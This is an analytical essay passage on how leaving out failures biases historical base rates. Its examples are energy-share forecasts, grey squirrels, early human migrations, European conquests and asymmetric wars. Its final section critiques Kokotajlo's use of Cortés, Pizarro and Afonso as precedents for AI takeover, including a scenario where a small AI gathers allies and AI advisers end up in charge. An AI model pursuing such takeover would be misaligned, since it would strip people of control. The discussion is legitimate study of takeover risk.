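Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist, extended the method to world energy in the 1970s. *Toward a New Energy History* (Gross and Needham, 2026) describes the resulting chart of wood, coal, oil and gas rising and falling in turn as one of the best-known images in the history of energy.

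With more than two competitors, the shares cannot all be logistic, because they must add up to 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic let each fuel grow logistically, level off and then decline logistically. At any time, one fuel is levelling off, and its share is whatever the others leave:

f_j = 1 − (sum of all other shares)

That fuel begins a logistic decline when the curve of its log odds meets a set criterion, and the next-oldest fuel then starts levelling off. A fuel's share therefore need not reach 100%, and in practice Marchetti and Nakicenovic found maximum shares of 60 to 70%. But once a fuel is in decline, nothing in the model can slow or reverse it. They noted that faster growth in nuclear power would have no effect on coal.

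They tested the method by fitting it only to data from 1900 to 1920 and extending the curves for 50 years, through a depression and a world war. The largest error they noted was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas, which is impressive for a 20-year sample. But they had chosen the model's rules after looking at energy histories that included those 50 years, so the test was not blind.

Their report predicted that over the next half-century coal would be phased out relatively quickly and gas would become dominant. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared Marchetti's forecast for the end of the century with what happened. The last column of the table adds figures for 2025.

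| Fuel | Forecast share, about 2000 | Actual share, about 2000 | Actual share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% | about 33% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | about 25% |
| Coal | 10% | 25% | about 28% |

The 2025 figures come from the Energy Institute's annual review, the standard industry source. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, report that coal supplied 166 exajoules of a total of just over 600, and that fossil fuels supplied 86.2% of the total. Gas had a 25.2% share in 2024, according to EnergyNow (2025), and grew at almost the same rate as total supply in 2025, with oil making up the rest of the fossil fuel share.

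If coal had kept falling from 10% at the pace Marchetti and Nakicenovic considered normal for the world energy system, it would have supplied only about 3% in 2025. Accounting choices cannot explain a gap this large between the projected and actual shares. The International Energy Agency's broader count, reported by KeyFacts Energy, puts fossil fuels at almost 80% of energy instead of 86%, which would reduce coal's share only slightly.

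A fuel's share can fall while its use grows. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years. A fuel whose share fell from 50% to 10% over that period would still have grown by 20%. Coal, oil, gas, nuclear and hydropower all reached record output in 2025, which a model of shares alone does not show.

### Nuclear power and the rate of past winners

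Nuclear power had supplied too little energy by the 1970s for Marchetti and Nakicenovic to estimate its long-term growth. They assumed that it would grow at the same rate as coal, oil and gas, whose growth rates had been almost identical. They made the same assumption for "Solfus", a hypothetical future source combining solar energy and nuclear fusion. They therefore based both growth rates on fuels that had already gained large markets.

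For nuclear power, this gave 6% of world energy in 2000, with 10% as a more optimistic alternative. The forecast level was modest, but the growth it assumed did not continue. At the assumed pace, nuclear power's share would have risen from 6% in 2000 to about 17% by 2025. DieselNet's *Energy institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the 2025 share at 5.2%. Nuclear power stalled after passing the few percent at which, under Fisher and Pry's rule, completion is assured.

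Plans at the time were even more optimistic. Marchetti and Nakicenovic cite an International Atomic Energy Agency figure of at least 430 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1990, if everything under construction or planned entered service. At the 75% utilisation they assumed, those plants would have generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours a year, roughly what the world's reactors produced 35 years later, in 2025. Marchetti and Nakicenovic allowed for delays. A forecaster who wants to correct for missing failures could go further and start from lists of planned and unfinished plants, because they include projects that owners later cancelled, whereas a series of operating plants includes only completed ones.

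Early growth can mislead forecasters even when a technology succeeds. Marchetti and Nakicenovic warn that new fuels often grow quickly at first with outside capital, then slow when their own revenue has to fund the growth, usually at 2 or 3% of the market. In some countries, gas had kept its early pace until it reached 10% of the market, possibly because it could use existing pipes. In West Germany, its growth had not yet slowed, and they suspected they might be overestimating it. Worldwide, gas turned out to be the fuel whose share they overestimated most.

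Some national forecasts failed more completely. The curves implied that oil would almost disappear as an energy source in West Germany, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands around 2000, which led Marchetti and Nakicenovic to wonder what cars would run on. They also expected nuclear power to replace coal as the dominant source of West German electricity, but Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

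### Why the energy curves broke

Devezas and colleagues report that the shares became almost flat from the mid-1980s. They cite the energy researcher Vaclav Smil's explanation that many forces reshaped the system after 1973, including a resurgence of coal, the contraction of nuclear power and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Evans and Nam link the end of nuclear power's rapid growth to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) finds that coal became the main source of growth in world energy supply between 1996 and 2005, as China industrialised.

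Changed conditions therefore explain much of the failure, but a different equation would have produced smaller errors under the same conditions. Wars and depressions had also disturbed the system before 1973, and the old trends had resumed each time. Marchetti and Nakicenovic concluded that the system absorbed such shocks, and their model did not allow a declining fuel to recover. The failure also began before the oil crisis, since Modis traces the first departures of coal and gas from the curves to the mid-1960s, more than ten years before the 1979 report. Supporters of the method expected these departures to disappear, and researchers at the institute where Marchetti had developed it were still publishing an unchanged model in 2002.

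The sample also made the trends look more reliable than they were. Marchetti and Nakicenovic examined about 300 examples and found consistently good fits, but the examples came from 60 databases on parts of one connected energy system, and the same few successful fuels kept reappearing. They therefore provide much less evidence than 300 separate technologies would, and hardly any about technologies that failed early.

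Later researchers have restored the fit by changing the competitors. Devezas and colleagues combined oil with gas, which come from similar places and often from the same companies, and treated improvements in energy efficiency as another competitor. Modis instead combined oil with coal, because both pollute heavily, and started the data in 1965. Both groupings have a rationale, but the researchers chose them after the original curves had failed. Logistic curves will fit some combination of fuels in most periods, so the new curves need to be tested on data that nobody used to choose the combination.

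That test has begun for Modis's forecasts, which use data up to 2020. He expected solar power to overtake wind after 2024. DieselNet reports that solar supplied 10.12 exajoules in 2025 and wind 9.77, so his forecast was right almost to the year. He also expected coal to decline slowly to 157 exajoules in 2025, but it rose to a record 166. The model was right about two young technologies that were both growing quickly within a small part of the market, but wrong about an old one that it again predicted would keep shrinking.

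Marchetti also came close on the timing of Solfus, his category for solar and fusion power. By 1987, he expected it to reach 1% of world energy in the mid-2020s. Solar power reached 1.7% in 2025, with no contribution from fusion.

Modis still assumes that logistic growth continues to completion under natural conditions, and claims that no ecological niche has ever remained incomplete under them. He treats wars, disasters and ill-conceived government decisions as unusual events that push a process off its path. Under that definition, a stalled replacement is never evidence against the model, because whatever stopped it counts as unnatural. Most waterbird colonisations in eastern Spain ended in local extinction, which suggests that incomplete growth is quite ordinary.

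### The advance of the grey squirrel

The model in *On the spatial spread of the grey squirrel in Britain* adds movement to competition. In one dimension, with z for position and D for how quickly squirrels disperse, the equation for greys in a model of this type is

∂N/∂t = D ∂²N/∂z² + r_N N[1 − (N + bR)/K_N]

and reds follow a matching equation. Just ahead of the advancing front, greys are rare and reds are at their carrying capacity K_R. Greys there multiply at a rate r_N(1 − bK_R/K_N), and a population that grows at a rate ρ while dispersing at random spreads at a speed of 2√(ρD). The front therefore moves at

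2√[D r_N(1 − bK_R/K_N)]

With Gramain's values for Scotland, this is about 74% of the speed at which greys would cross empty woodland. Okubo and colleagues' model produced fronts that moved at typical observed speeds and a realistic map of where both species lived.

The model predicted the right direction for much of England and Wales, where greys kept the ground they had taken and reds did not return. But the match in speed is weaker evidence that competition was the cause than it seems. The researchers found that the model's solutions look similar to those for a single species spreading without competitors, and that competition only slows the advance. A model in which reds vanished for some other reason could therefore produce much the same front.

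*The spatial spread of the grey squirrel in Britain* lists three proposed explanations for the loss of red squirrels: competition, environmental changes unrelated to greys, and disease brought by greys. *Modelling the spatial dynamics of parapoxvirus disease in red and grey squirrels* (Rushton, Lurz and colleagues, 2002) simulated how the squirrelpox virus could spread between individual animals in fragmented populations. *Disease threats posed by alien species* used a model with infection and predicted that the two species would overlap for three or four years before the reds disappeared, which matched field observations in Cumbria. A model with competition alone may fit the map while attributing to competition losses caused by the virus.

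The assumption about movement has a similar weakness. According to Discover Wildlife's *Grey squirrel spread is our fault*, genetic analysis shows that Britain's greys are a patchwork of isolated and rather inbred populations rather than one advancing front. Aberdeen's greys are most closely related to those in Hampshire, at the other end of Britain. People carried squirrels around the country, some as gifts from the Duke of Bedford. A value of D estimated from the overall rate of spread would include this human transport, so it would overestimate how fast greys can reach new woodland now that people have largely stopped moving them.

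These are faults in the equation, and a larger sample of woods that greys had taken would probably not have exposed them. The sample still matters, because it came from one invasion that greys were winning while the pine marten was absent from most of the area. The greys' later retreat from parts of Ireland, and their lower presence in Scottish woods with more martens, depended on the presence of martens, which had hardly varied in the data.

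A small addition to the equation shows what the return of martens could do. Suppose that martens kill greys at a rate m and leave reds alone. The greys' growth equation then gains a term −mN. A few greys arriving among reds can increase only if

m/r_N < 1 − bK_R/K_N

which is 0.54 with Gramain's values. Established greys, meanwhile, level off at K_N(1 − m/r_N), and a few surviving reds can recover among them if

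m/r_N > 1 − K_R/(aK_N)

which is 0.55. The two thresholds almost coincide because the product of the competition coefficients, ab, is very close to 1. If martens kill greys at half of the greys' maximum growth rate, the model still predicts complete replacement by greys. At 60%, it predicts the complete return of reds, provided that some reds survive nearby.

Real woods would change less abruptly, because martens do not hunt at a constant rate and the coefficients vary with forest type. *Disease threats posed by alien species* reports that, in a different model that includes infection, people in Cumbria would have to kill more than 60% of greys to stop the decline of reds.

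Gramain fitted his own model to Scottish records from 2011 to 2016 and compared its predictions with records from 2006 to 2019. Some of those years fall outside the fitting period, so this is a stricter test than matching a single historical advance. But three later years is a short time to detect a reversal that, in Ireland, became clear only about a century after greys arrived.

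## How often did human expansions and conquests fail, stall or reverse?

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) had spread there from Africa. If this is counted as one contact event, it was a completed turnover, although most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA. But modern humans had reached the region several times before, and some of those earlier groups have no known descendants there.

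### Modern humans who left little trace

| Place | Date (years ago) | Evidence of modern humans | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skhul and Qafzeh caves, Israel | about 120,000–90,000 | Skeletons, several of them buried | Neanderthals in nearby caves about 60,000 years ago |
| Mandrin Cave, France | 56,800–51,700 | A child's tooth and small stone points | Neanderthals in the same cave |
| Zlatý kůň, Czech Republic | at least 45,000 | Genome from a skull | No detectable contribution to later Europeans |
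| Ust'-Ishim, western Siberia | about 45,000 | Genome from a thigh bone | Little or no trace in living people |
| Oase, Romania | about 40,000 | Genome from a jaw | No detectable contribution to later Europeans |

Researchers disagree about several of these cases. Some regard the people of Skhul and Qafzeh as a failed expansion out of Africa, while others think the African population extended its range for a time when the climate was wetter. Thousands of years separate them from the later Neanderthals nearby, so the two groups may never have met, in which case this was not a contact event.

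Mandrin provides better evidence of contact. *The three waves* (2023) reports Neanderthal teeth and Neanderthal-style stone tools in five layers above the modern human layer. The newcomers arrived at most a year after the previous Neanderthal occupation. According to the paper, archaeologists have identified no other site where modern humans and Neanderthals alternated in this way. However, the evidence that the newcomers were modern humans is mainly one tooth and the resemblance of their stone points to points from the Levant, which some archaeologists consider too little.

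The three genomes are firm evidence that these individuals were modern humans, but weaker evidence about how their populations ended. A lineage may die out, or larger groups that arrive later may absorb it until its contribution is too small to detect. The Oase man had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back, so his people met Neanderthals or their recent descendants. But later modern humans, not Neanderthals, may have replaced his people. This resembles clonal interference in yeast, where one new lineage often loses to another. The Ust'-Ishim man's genome is even weaker evidence about competition with Neanderthals, because nobody knows whether any lived near him.

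A group can also fail in one region and succeed in another. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* (2022) reports that researchers increasingly interpret early modern human sites such as Bacho Kiro, in Bulgaria, as a "possibly unsuccessful migration" into Europe. But the genomes from Bacho Kiro are related to those of present-day East Asians, so the migrants' wider population did leave descendants.

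The number of failures therefore depends on what counts as a failure. If an attempt failed only when Neanderthals lived in the area afterwards, the failures are Mandrin and Skhul and Qafzeh (counted as one event), and modern humans succeeded in one of three attempts. If every row of the table is a separate failure, they succeeded in one of six. Both calculations treat the final spread as a single success, although it consisted of many local contacts. The paper's models predict that the two populations overlapped for 1,400 to 2,900 years in France and northern Spain, but the overlap across Europe as a whole may have exceeded 14,000 years.

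Both rates probably leave out failures that nobody has found. A small group that lived in a region for a few generations would leave few bones, and archaeologists have sometimes assigned sites without bones to Neanderthals by default. *Analysis of Site Formation and Assemblage Integrity* (2015) assumed that Neanderthals and modern humans never shared a territory, and found no modern humans in Europe before about 41,400 years ago, the oldest likely date for the Oase jaw. It therefore explicitly attributed everything older to Neanderthals. Under that rule, a failed expansion can enter the record only if it leaves identifiable human remains, whereas a successful one eventually leaves many. Evidence from Mandrin and Zlatý kůň has since pushed the first arrival back by several thousand years or more.

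### Expeditions after 1492

European expansion after 1492 left written records, but historians have not given equal attention to its successes and failures. Vergara and Quiroz (2024), in *Extending Conquest History*, observe that scholars have concentrated on the centres of the Aztec and Inca empires. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has used the conquests of Mexico and Peru as precedents for AI takeover. The table compares these two conquests with ventures that failed, stalled or took centuries. Force sizes are approximate because contemporary accounts disagree.

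| Venture | Force | Opponent | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | 500 Spaniards at first, with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies by the end | Aztec empire | 1519–1521 | Capital captured |
| Pizarro in Peru | 170 Spaniards at first, later reinforcements and Andean allies | Inca empire, divided by civil war | 1532–1572 | Ruler captured in 1532, last Inca stronghold in 1572 |
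| Ayllón on the Atlantic coast of North America | 600 colonists | Coastal peoples, hunger and disease | A few months in 1526 | Colony abandoned, about 150 survivors |
| Narváez in Florida | 300 men on the march inland | Apalachee and others, hunger and shipwreck | 1528–1536 | Four survivors reached Mexico |
| De Soto in southeastern North America | 600 men | Several large chiefdoms | 1539–1543 | About half survived, no colony |
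| Alvarado's march towards Quito | 500 Spaniards and over 1,000 Indigenous conscripts | Cold, altitude and rival Spaniards | 1534–1535 | Army handed to the rivals |
| The Welsers, German bankers, in Venezuela | Repeated expeditions of up to several hundred men | Many Indigenous peoples | 1528–1556 | Company lost the province, Spain kept it |
| Spain against the Mapuche in southern Chile | 150 Spaniards at first, a standing army after 1600 | Mapuche | From about 1550 to the end of Spanish rule | Spain lost most of its southern towns after 1598, Chile occupied the region by 1883 |
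| Portugal at Aden | Over 1,000 Portuguese, with Indian troops | City garrison | One day's assault in 1513 | Attack repelled |
| Portugal on the coast of China | A few ships in each battle | Ming fleet | 1521–1522 | Two defeats, later settlement at Macau with Chinese permission |
| Europeans in inland Africa | Coastal forts from the 1480s, colonial armies later | African states, malaria and yellow fever | About 400 years | Most of the interior colonised between 1880 and 1914 |

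These cases were selected because they are well known, so the proportion that failed can't be used to estimate how often expansions failed in general. They do show that a model based only on the first two rows would be misleading. Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, took more than three times as many men to North America as Pizarro had at first. An analyst who estimated the Spaniards' advantage from Peru and applied it to de Soto's expedition would have expected an easy victory. But southeastern North America had no single ruler whose capture could paralyse an empire, and de Soto found no allies as powerful as those who had helped Cortés.

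Several ventures failed without a decisive defeat by residents. Hunger and disease did much of the damage to Ayllón's colony and Narváez's expedition. Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, crossed a snow-covered pass in the Andes with heavy losses. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, writes that Alvarado then learned that another conquistador, Diego de Almagro, had already founded a Spanish city in the area. Lovell (2026), in *The Conquest That Never Was*, reports that Alvarado had to transfer his forces to his rivals. His expedition failed, yet the region became Spanish at almost the same time. Dyck adds that most histories of the conquest of Peru mention the expedition only in passing, which is an example of a reporting filter.

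### What the successes required

Even in the two famous conquests, most of the winning side was Indigenous, a fact left out of the usual summary of a few hundred men against an empire. Dyck finds that eight recent books on the conquests emphasise, in various ways, alliances with Indigenous groups, who often had their own reasons to fight. The Tlaxcalans and other peoples of central Mexico joined the Spaniards to overthrow the Aztecs, and thousands of Cañari warriors accompanied a Spanish captain in what is now Ecuador. Three of the historians he reviews regard the conquest of Guatemala as at least as much an Indigenous enterprise as a Spanish one.

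Leaving out the allies exaggerates the newcomers' advantage, much as leaving out founders exaggerated how fast introduced birds multiplied. Suppose that 1,000 Spaniards and 50,000 allies defeat an army of 100,000. If an analyst credits the victory to the Spaniards alone, each of them appears to have been worth 100 enemy soldiers. With the allies included, the winners were outnumbered only about two to one. The Spaniards may still have been essential, because they brought steel, horses and a cause to unite around, but the analyst can't infer how much they contributed from the first ratio.

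The dates of these conquests can also be misleading. Dyck discusses what the historian Matthew Restall calls the "myth of completion", the belief that Spain quickly finished conquering a region. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala allied with the Spaniards and then rebelled against them twice, the second time from 1533 to 1535. In Peru, Inca resistance continued for about 40 years after Pizarro captured the emperor. The Mapuche resisted for some three centuries, so it is hard to classify their eventual defeat as either a success or a failure for the newcomers.

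### Colonisation by country

To calculate how often European conquest succeeded, researchers need a list that includes places Europeans did not conquer. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) covers 111 non-European countries with more than half a million people and enough data. Together, these countries held 95% of the population outside Europe. A country counts as colonised if one of eight Western European powers ruled most of its territory at any time between 1462 and 1945. By this definition, Europeans colonised 92 of the 111, or 83%.

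The researchers dated each colonisation to the first year a European power effectively ruled at least 20% of the country's present territory. Sorting their dates by region gives the following totals.

| Colonised by the end of | Americas (25 countries) | Elsewhere (86 countries) | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 22 | 2 | 22% |
| 1700 | 24 | 4 | 25% |
| 1800 | 25 | 10 | 32% |
| 1900 | 25 | 55 | 72% |
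| 1936 | 25 | 67 | 83% |

By 1800, Europeans had colonised all 25 countries in the Americas but only ten (12%) of the others. Two of those ten, Cape Verde and Mauritius, were uninhabited when Europeans arrived. Of the 43 countries on the African mainland, only Angola, Mozambique and South Africa have colonisation dates before 1800, while 32 have dates between 1880 and 1914. A study ending in 1800 would have recorded over 300 years of European presence on the African coast as a stall.

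Countries colonised early also tended to have less advanced technology in 1500. Ertan and colleagues used an index that rates each region's technology in that year from 0 to 1. The average is 0.23 for countries colonised before 1842, 0.41 for those colonised later and 0.64 for those never colonised. Agriculture began on average about 3,050 years ago in the first group and 6,960 years ago in the last. Countries with longer histories of farming and organised states were less likely to become colonies, as were countries farther from Europe. Malaria delayed colonisation but had no significant effect on whether it eventually happened.

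Early development, geography and disease together account for more than half of the variation in which countries Europeans colonised. A base rate drawn from the sixteenth century would therefore apply mainly to relatively weak resident populations. The correlations do not show how much each factor mattered, because technology, population density and disease history often varied together. But they are good evidence that contacts differed in systematic ways that a single rate omits.

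The 83% figure leaves out many of the failures in the previous table because they happened in countries counted as successes. The United States has a single colonisation date of 1650, although three expeditions had failed there earlier. Ecuador counts as a success from 1534, when Alvarado failed there, and Chile from 1540, despite Mapuche resistance. Countries are also unequal units of conquest. Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua each count as a separate success in 1524, although the Spanish campaigns in Central America were closely connected. European activity also determined many of the borders used to divide the data.

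Seven of the 19 countries that count as never colonised, including Kazakhstan and Georgia, were under Russian rule for long periods, so counting Russia as a colonising power would raise the rate to 89%. But the 19 also include Taiwan, where seventeenth-century Dutch and Spanish settlements did not last. Omani forces expelled the Portuguese from Oman and Zanzibar, but Oman is not among the 111 countries.

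### Rule and replacement

Colonisation also differs from replacement, since Europeans did not replace the populations of most of the countries they ruled. Putterman and Weil, cited by Ertan and colleagues, estimated where the ancestors of today's populations lived in 1500. In 11.5% of countries, less than a tenth of today's ancestry comes from people who lived there in 1500. About 80% of the world's people live in countries where that share is at least nine-tenths. These figures include European countries, so the share of countries with near-complete replacement would be somewhat higher outside Europe.

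The distinction also matters for reversals. Nearly all of Europe's overseas colonies have become independent, so a count of political control today would show almost complete reversal. But in the United States, Australia and much of Latin America, the people who took power at independence were largely descendants of the colonisers. Ertan and colleagues argue that colonisation in such places was never really reversed. India regained its independence with much the same population as before. Europeans colonised both India and Australia, but only Australia resembles the outcome of a replacement model.

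### Wars between unequal sides

One country may have had several contacts, which a count by country would miss, so wars are a useful second unit. Arreguin-Toft (2005), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined 200 wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 2003. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the strong side's total to allow for its other commitments, and the result still had to be at least five times its opponent's power. A conflict counted as a war if it caused 1,000 battle deaths a year.

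The strong side won 71.5% of these wars, but its success rate fell steadily.

| Period | Wars | Won by the strong side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

With samples of this size, the difference between the first and last periods is unlikely to be due to chance. Arreguin-Toft considers the spread of modern weapons, the rise of nationalism and differences between democratic and authoritarian armies, but argues that the two sides' choices of strategy matter more. A forecaster who used nineteenth-century wars to predict the outcomes of late twentieth-century wars would have overestimated the strong side's chances by more than 30 percentage points.

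The total also contains a case of censoring. The percentages for the four periods correspond to 141 victories for the strong side in 198 wars, whereas 71.5% of 200 is 143, so the two remaining wars must both count as victories for the strong side. Arreguin-Toft identifies the wars he left out of the four periods as Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003. The Taliban regained control of Afghanistan in 2021, so at least one of these victories was later reversed.

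These data measure something narrower than how often newcomers succeed. The strong side in a war may be a foreign invader or a government fighting rebels, and victory may mean a limited concession instead of lasting control. The minimum of 1,000 deaths excludes both cases where residents surrendered with little fighting and small expeditions that starved or turned back. Ayllón and Alvarado would not appear in a similar dataset for the sixteenth century. Arreguin-Toft also excluded the few wars in which the balance of forces became much more even, and the effect on the rate is unclear.

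His definition of power also makes it hard to include the conquistadors, because it measures population and troops but leaves out technology, which he treats as a multiplier of power. By that measure, Pizarro's small force on the ground in Peru was far weaker than the Inca army, so his conquest would count as a victory for the weak side. Weak sides won 57 of 200 wars since 1800, but most of those victories went to defenders resisting a larger power, which is very different from conquering an empire.

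### Amazonian societies after contact

The opposite selection problem arises when researchers study only the resident populations that survived. In *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014) analysed censuses of the 238 contacted Indigenous societies that remain in Brazil. They defined contact as the start of sustained peaceful relations with outsiders, and violence and disease had often reduced a population by then.

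In 22 societies with earlier estimates, the population was on average 5.5 times larger before contact than at contact. In 24 societies with repeated censuses, the population fell another 43% on average after contact, reaching its lowest point about nine years later. Together these averages imply a total loss of around 90%, though the two samples differ. Three out of four census series that captured a crash showed a decline of more than 80%.

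The survivors then recovered quickly. About 85% of the populations grew over the period after contact. From ten years after contact, the median growth rate was 4% a year, which would double a population in about 18 years. Some of this growth came from immigration and groups merging. Hamilton and colleagues describe the surviving populations as remarkably resilient and suggest that future contacts need not lead to extinction.

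That conclusion needs caution because societies that disappeared are absent from the censuses. The researchers state that colonisation caused the extinction of about 75% of known societies in Brazil, a figure from outside their dataset. If the 238 societies are the surviving quarter, about 710 others have disappeared. The sample is therefore good evidence of how survivors recovered, but it cannot show how often societies recovered after contact.

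The problem also affects their simulations of the next 100 years. In these, 98% of populations that started with two people died out, compared with almost none that started with more than 500. But the researchers estimated the effect of contact from 24 societies that had survived it. Societies that suffered worse epidemics or more violence were less likely to remain in the data, so the simulations probably underestimate the risk from contact like that of the past.

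*Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (2016) reports that death rates from contact epidemics in Amazonia have declined over the last century, and argues that medical care and food can reduce them further. The historical loss of 75% of societies may therefore overstate the risk of a well-organised contact today. It still matters for a historical base rate, because including the missing societies makes contact look more dangerous for residents, whereas including the failed expeditions makes newcomers look less successful.

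### Was the early military advantage real?

Historians disagree about how strong Europeans were before the Industrial Revolution, and part of the dispute is about failures that are left out. According to the influential military revolution thesis, wars within Europe produced better guns, tactics and states, which then made overseas conquest possible. Sharman (2018) rejects this thesis in *Myths of military revolution*, arguing that Europeans expanded by gaining local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states they could not defeat. The expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas were usually small and lacked the large armies and new tactics that characterised warfare in Europe.

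Sharman developed the argument in his 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*. The Times Higher Education review of the book reports that European states fielded large professional armies against a non-European enemy only in North Africa and eastern Europe, where they fought the Ottoman Empire and lost more often than they won. The review accepts that Europe had a technological advantage between 1800 and 1950. It adds that a history of European power looks very different if it ends in 2019, after the empires had collapsed, instead of in 1939. On this view, historians who knew that Europe eventually dominated the world wrongly assumed that it was already superior in earlier centuries.

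The economic historian Philip Hoffman disagrees. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), he points out that industrialisation cannot explain conquests made before 1800, when it had scarcely begun even in Britain. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak*, which compares the two books, Hoffman argues that competition between rulers led Europeans to improve gunpowder weapons and adapt them to warships, so they could often defeat Asian powers. He also argues that the resulting wars helped make the Industrial Revolution possible.

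Ertan and colleagues' dates support part of each argument. Hoffman is right that much of the conquest came before industrialisation, since 35 of the 92 colonised countries were colonised by 1800. But 25 of those 35 are in the Americas, where disease killed a large share of the residents, who had no steel weapons or horses. Success there is weak evidence that European armies were superior to those of Asia. Outside the Americas, Europeans had colonised only eight countries with existing residents by 1800, which fits Sharman's account better.

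But those eight include India, Indonesia and what is now Bangladesh, so counting by population instead of by country would considerably strengthen Hoffman's case. In the 1790s, Britain's East India Company had more revenue than any Indian state, largely from Bengal. It also commanded the sea, which helped it defeat the kingdom of Mysore. Local allies and Indian bankers were important in these conquests too, so alliances and military strength are only partly competing explanations.

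The early Portuguese record is similarly mixed. Portuguese fleets captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and took control of Hormuz in 1515. But their defeats at Aden and off China are evidence that ships with cannon could not overcome every opponent. Considering only the victories or only the defeats would misrepresent how effective naval guns were. Because all of these contacts involved coastal cities or fleets, they are better evidence of an advantage at sea than of an ability to conquer large territories on land.

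Sharman's choice of cases can also influence his conclusion. European victories over the Ottomans became much more common from the 1680s, so the balance of wins and losses depends on the years included. The end of the European empires after 1945 is strong evidence that European rule was reversible, but weaker evidence about European military strength in 1550 or 1750. To settle the military question, historians would need a list of early battles and expeditions compiled without regard to who won, with local allies counted on each side.

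## How do arguments about AI takeover use past replacements?

People who argue about AI takeover use past replacements to show that replacement can happen, to explain how it happens, or to estimate how often it happens. Leaving out failed attempts affects these three uses very differently.

| Purpose | Example of a claim | Evidence needed | Effect of leaving out failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A small force can conquer an empire | One genuine success | None |
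| Mechanism | It wins by recruiting local allies | Successes studied in detail, with failures for comparison | Hides which factors made the difference |
| Frequency | Small forces usually conquer empires | A count of successes and failures | Makes success look too common |

Cortés captured the Aztec capital, and discovering a hundred more expeditions that starved on the way to Mexico wouldn't change that. His campaign shows in detail how he won, but a historian can't tell which of his methods mattered without looking at commanders who used the same methods and lost. Geddes found the same limit in studies of successful economies. Calculating how often attempts succeed also requires counting the failures. Three successes give a rate of 100% if nobody else tried, but 10% if there were also 27 failures.

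*Analogy bank for AI safety* sets out the logic of an argument by analogy: B leads to C, A resembles B in the relevant ways, so A leads to C. Most objections to historical analogies about AI concern the resemblance between A and B. Leaving failed takeovers out of the evidence weakens the premise that B leads to C, because B may do so only occasionally. For example, two people could debate whether an AI resembles a conquistador without asking how often conquistadors succeeded.

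### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses past conquests to argue about AI takeover. Afonso de Albuquerque was a Portuguese commander who set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo concludes that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning, little knowledge of the place and serious divisions in its own ranks. He infers that takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is more plausible than people sometimes think.

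This is a claim about possibility. Kokotajlo later explained that he was answering some researchers who held that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. In one version of their argument, China is far more capable than any individual person but still can't take over the world, so an AI would also have to be far more capable than any person. Kokotajlo did not need to count failures, because a single counterexample refutes a rule that allows no exceptions.

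However, the conquests are only a partial counterexample. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Cortés did not start with most of the power in Mexico, but by then his side was roughly as large as his opponent's. The case is therefore better evidence that a newcomer can gather power from residents than that a weaker side can beat a much stronger one. Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson for AI, suggesting that readers imagine a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers end up in charge.

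The argument can easily slide from showing that takeover is possible to suggesting how often it happens. In a later comment on the AI Impacts essay, Kokotajlo illustrates the essay's importance with a probability from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Kokotajlo says Carlsmith gave "a mere 40%" chance that misaligned AI systems would take over, assuming they had already escaped, sought power and caused at least a trillion dollars of damage. If Carlsmith had kept that number low because he thought takeover required overwhelming power, the conquests would be a good reason to raise it. But they can't show that 40% is too low, because that depends on how often attempts fail.

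### Were there few failures?

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that all three conquerors came from the same small region within a few decades, and that dozens of less successful but still impressive ones followed. He also denies that the conquistadors had many failures and a few successes. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell, while the Portuguese had no comparable second region where they could have failed. He reports that he had never heard of Afonso when he began writing, and that he found him after predicting that a third story like those of Cortés and Pizarro would exist.

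That prediction is a weak test, because he was looking for another success. If Iberian commanders made 20 serious attempts at conquest, each with a 50% chance of success, three or more successes would be almost certain. With a 15% chance each, three or more would still occur about 60% of the time. With 100 attempts, three or more would be almost certain at either rate. The clustering of the cases is better evidence that something about Spain and Portugal mattered, but a region that sends out more expeditions will also produce more successes.

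The claim that failures were few does not fit the historical record. Ayllón, Narváez, de Soto and Alvarado all failed between 1526 and 1543, and the Mapuche held off Spain for centuries. The Portuguese also had more than one chance to fail in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso completed his plan by 1513, but in that year Afonso attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and its garrison drove him off.

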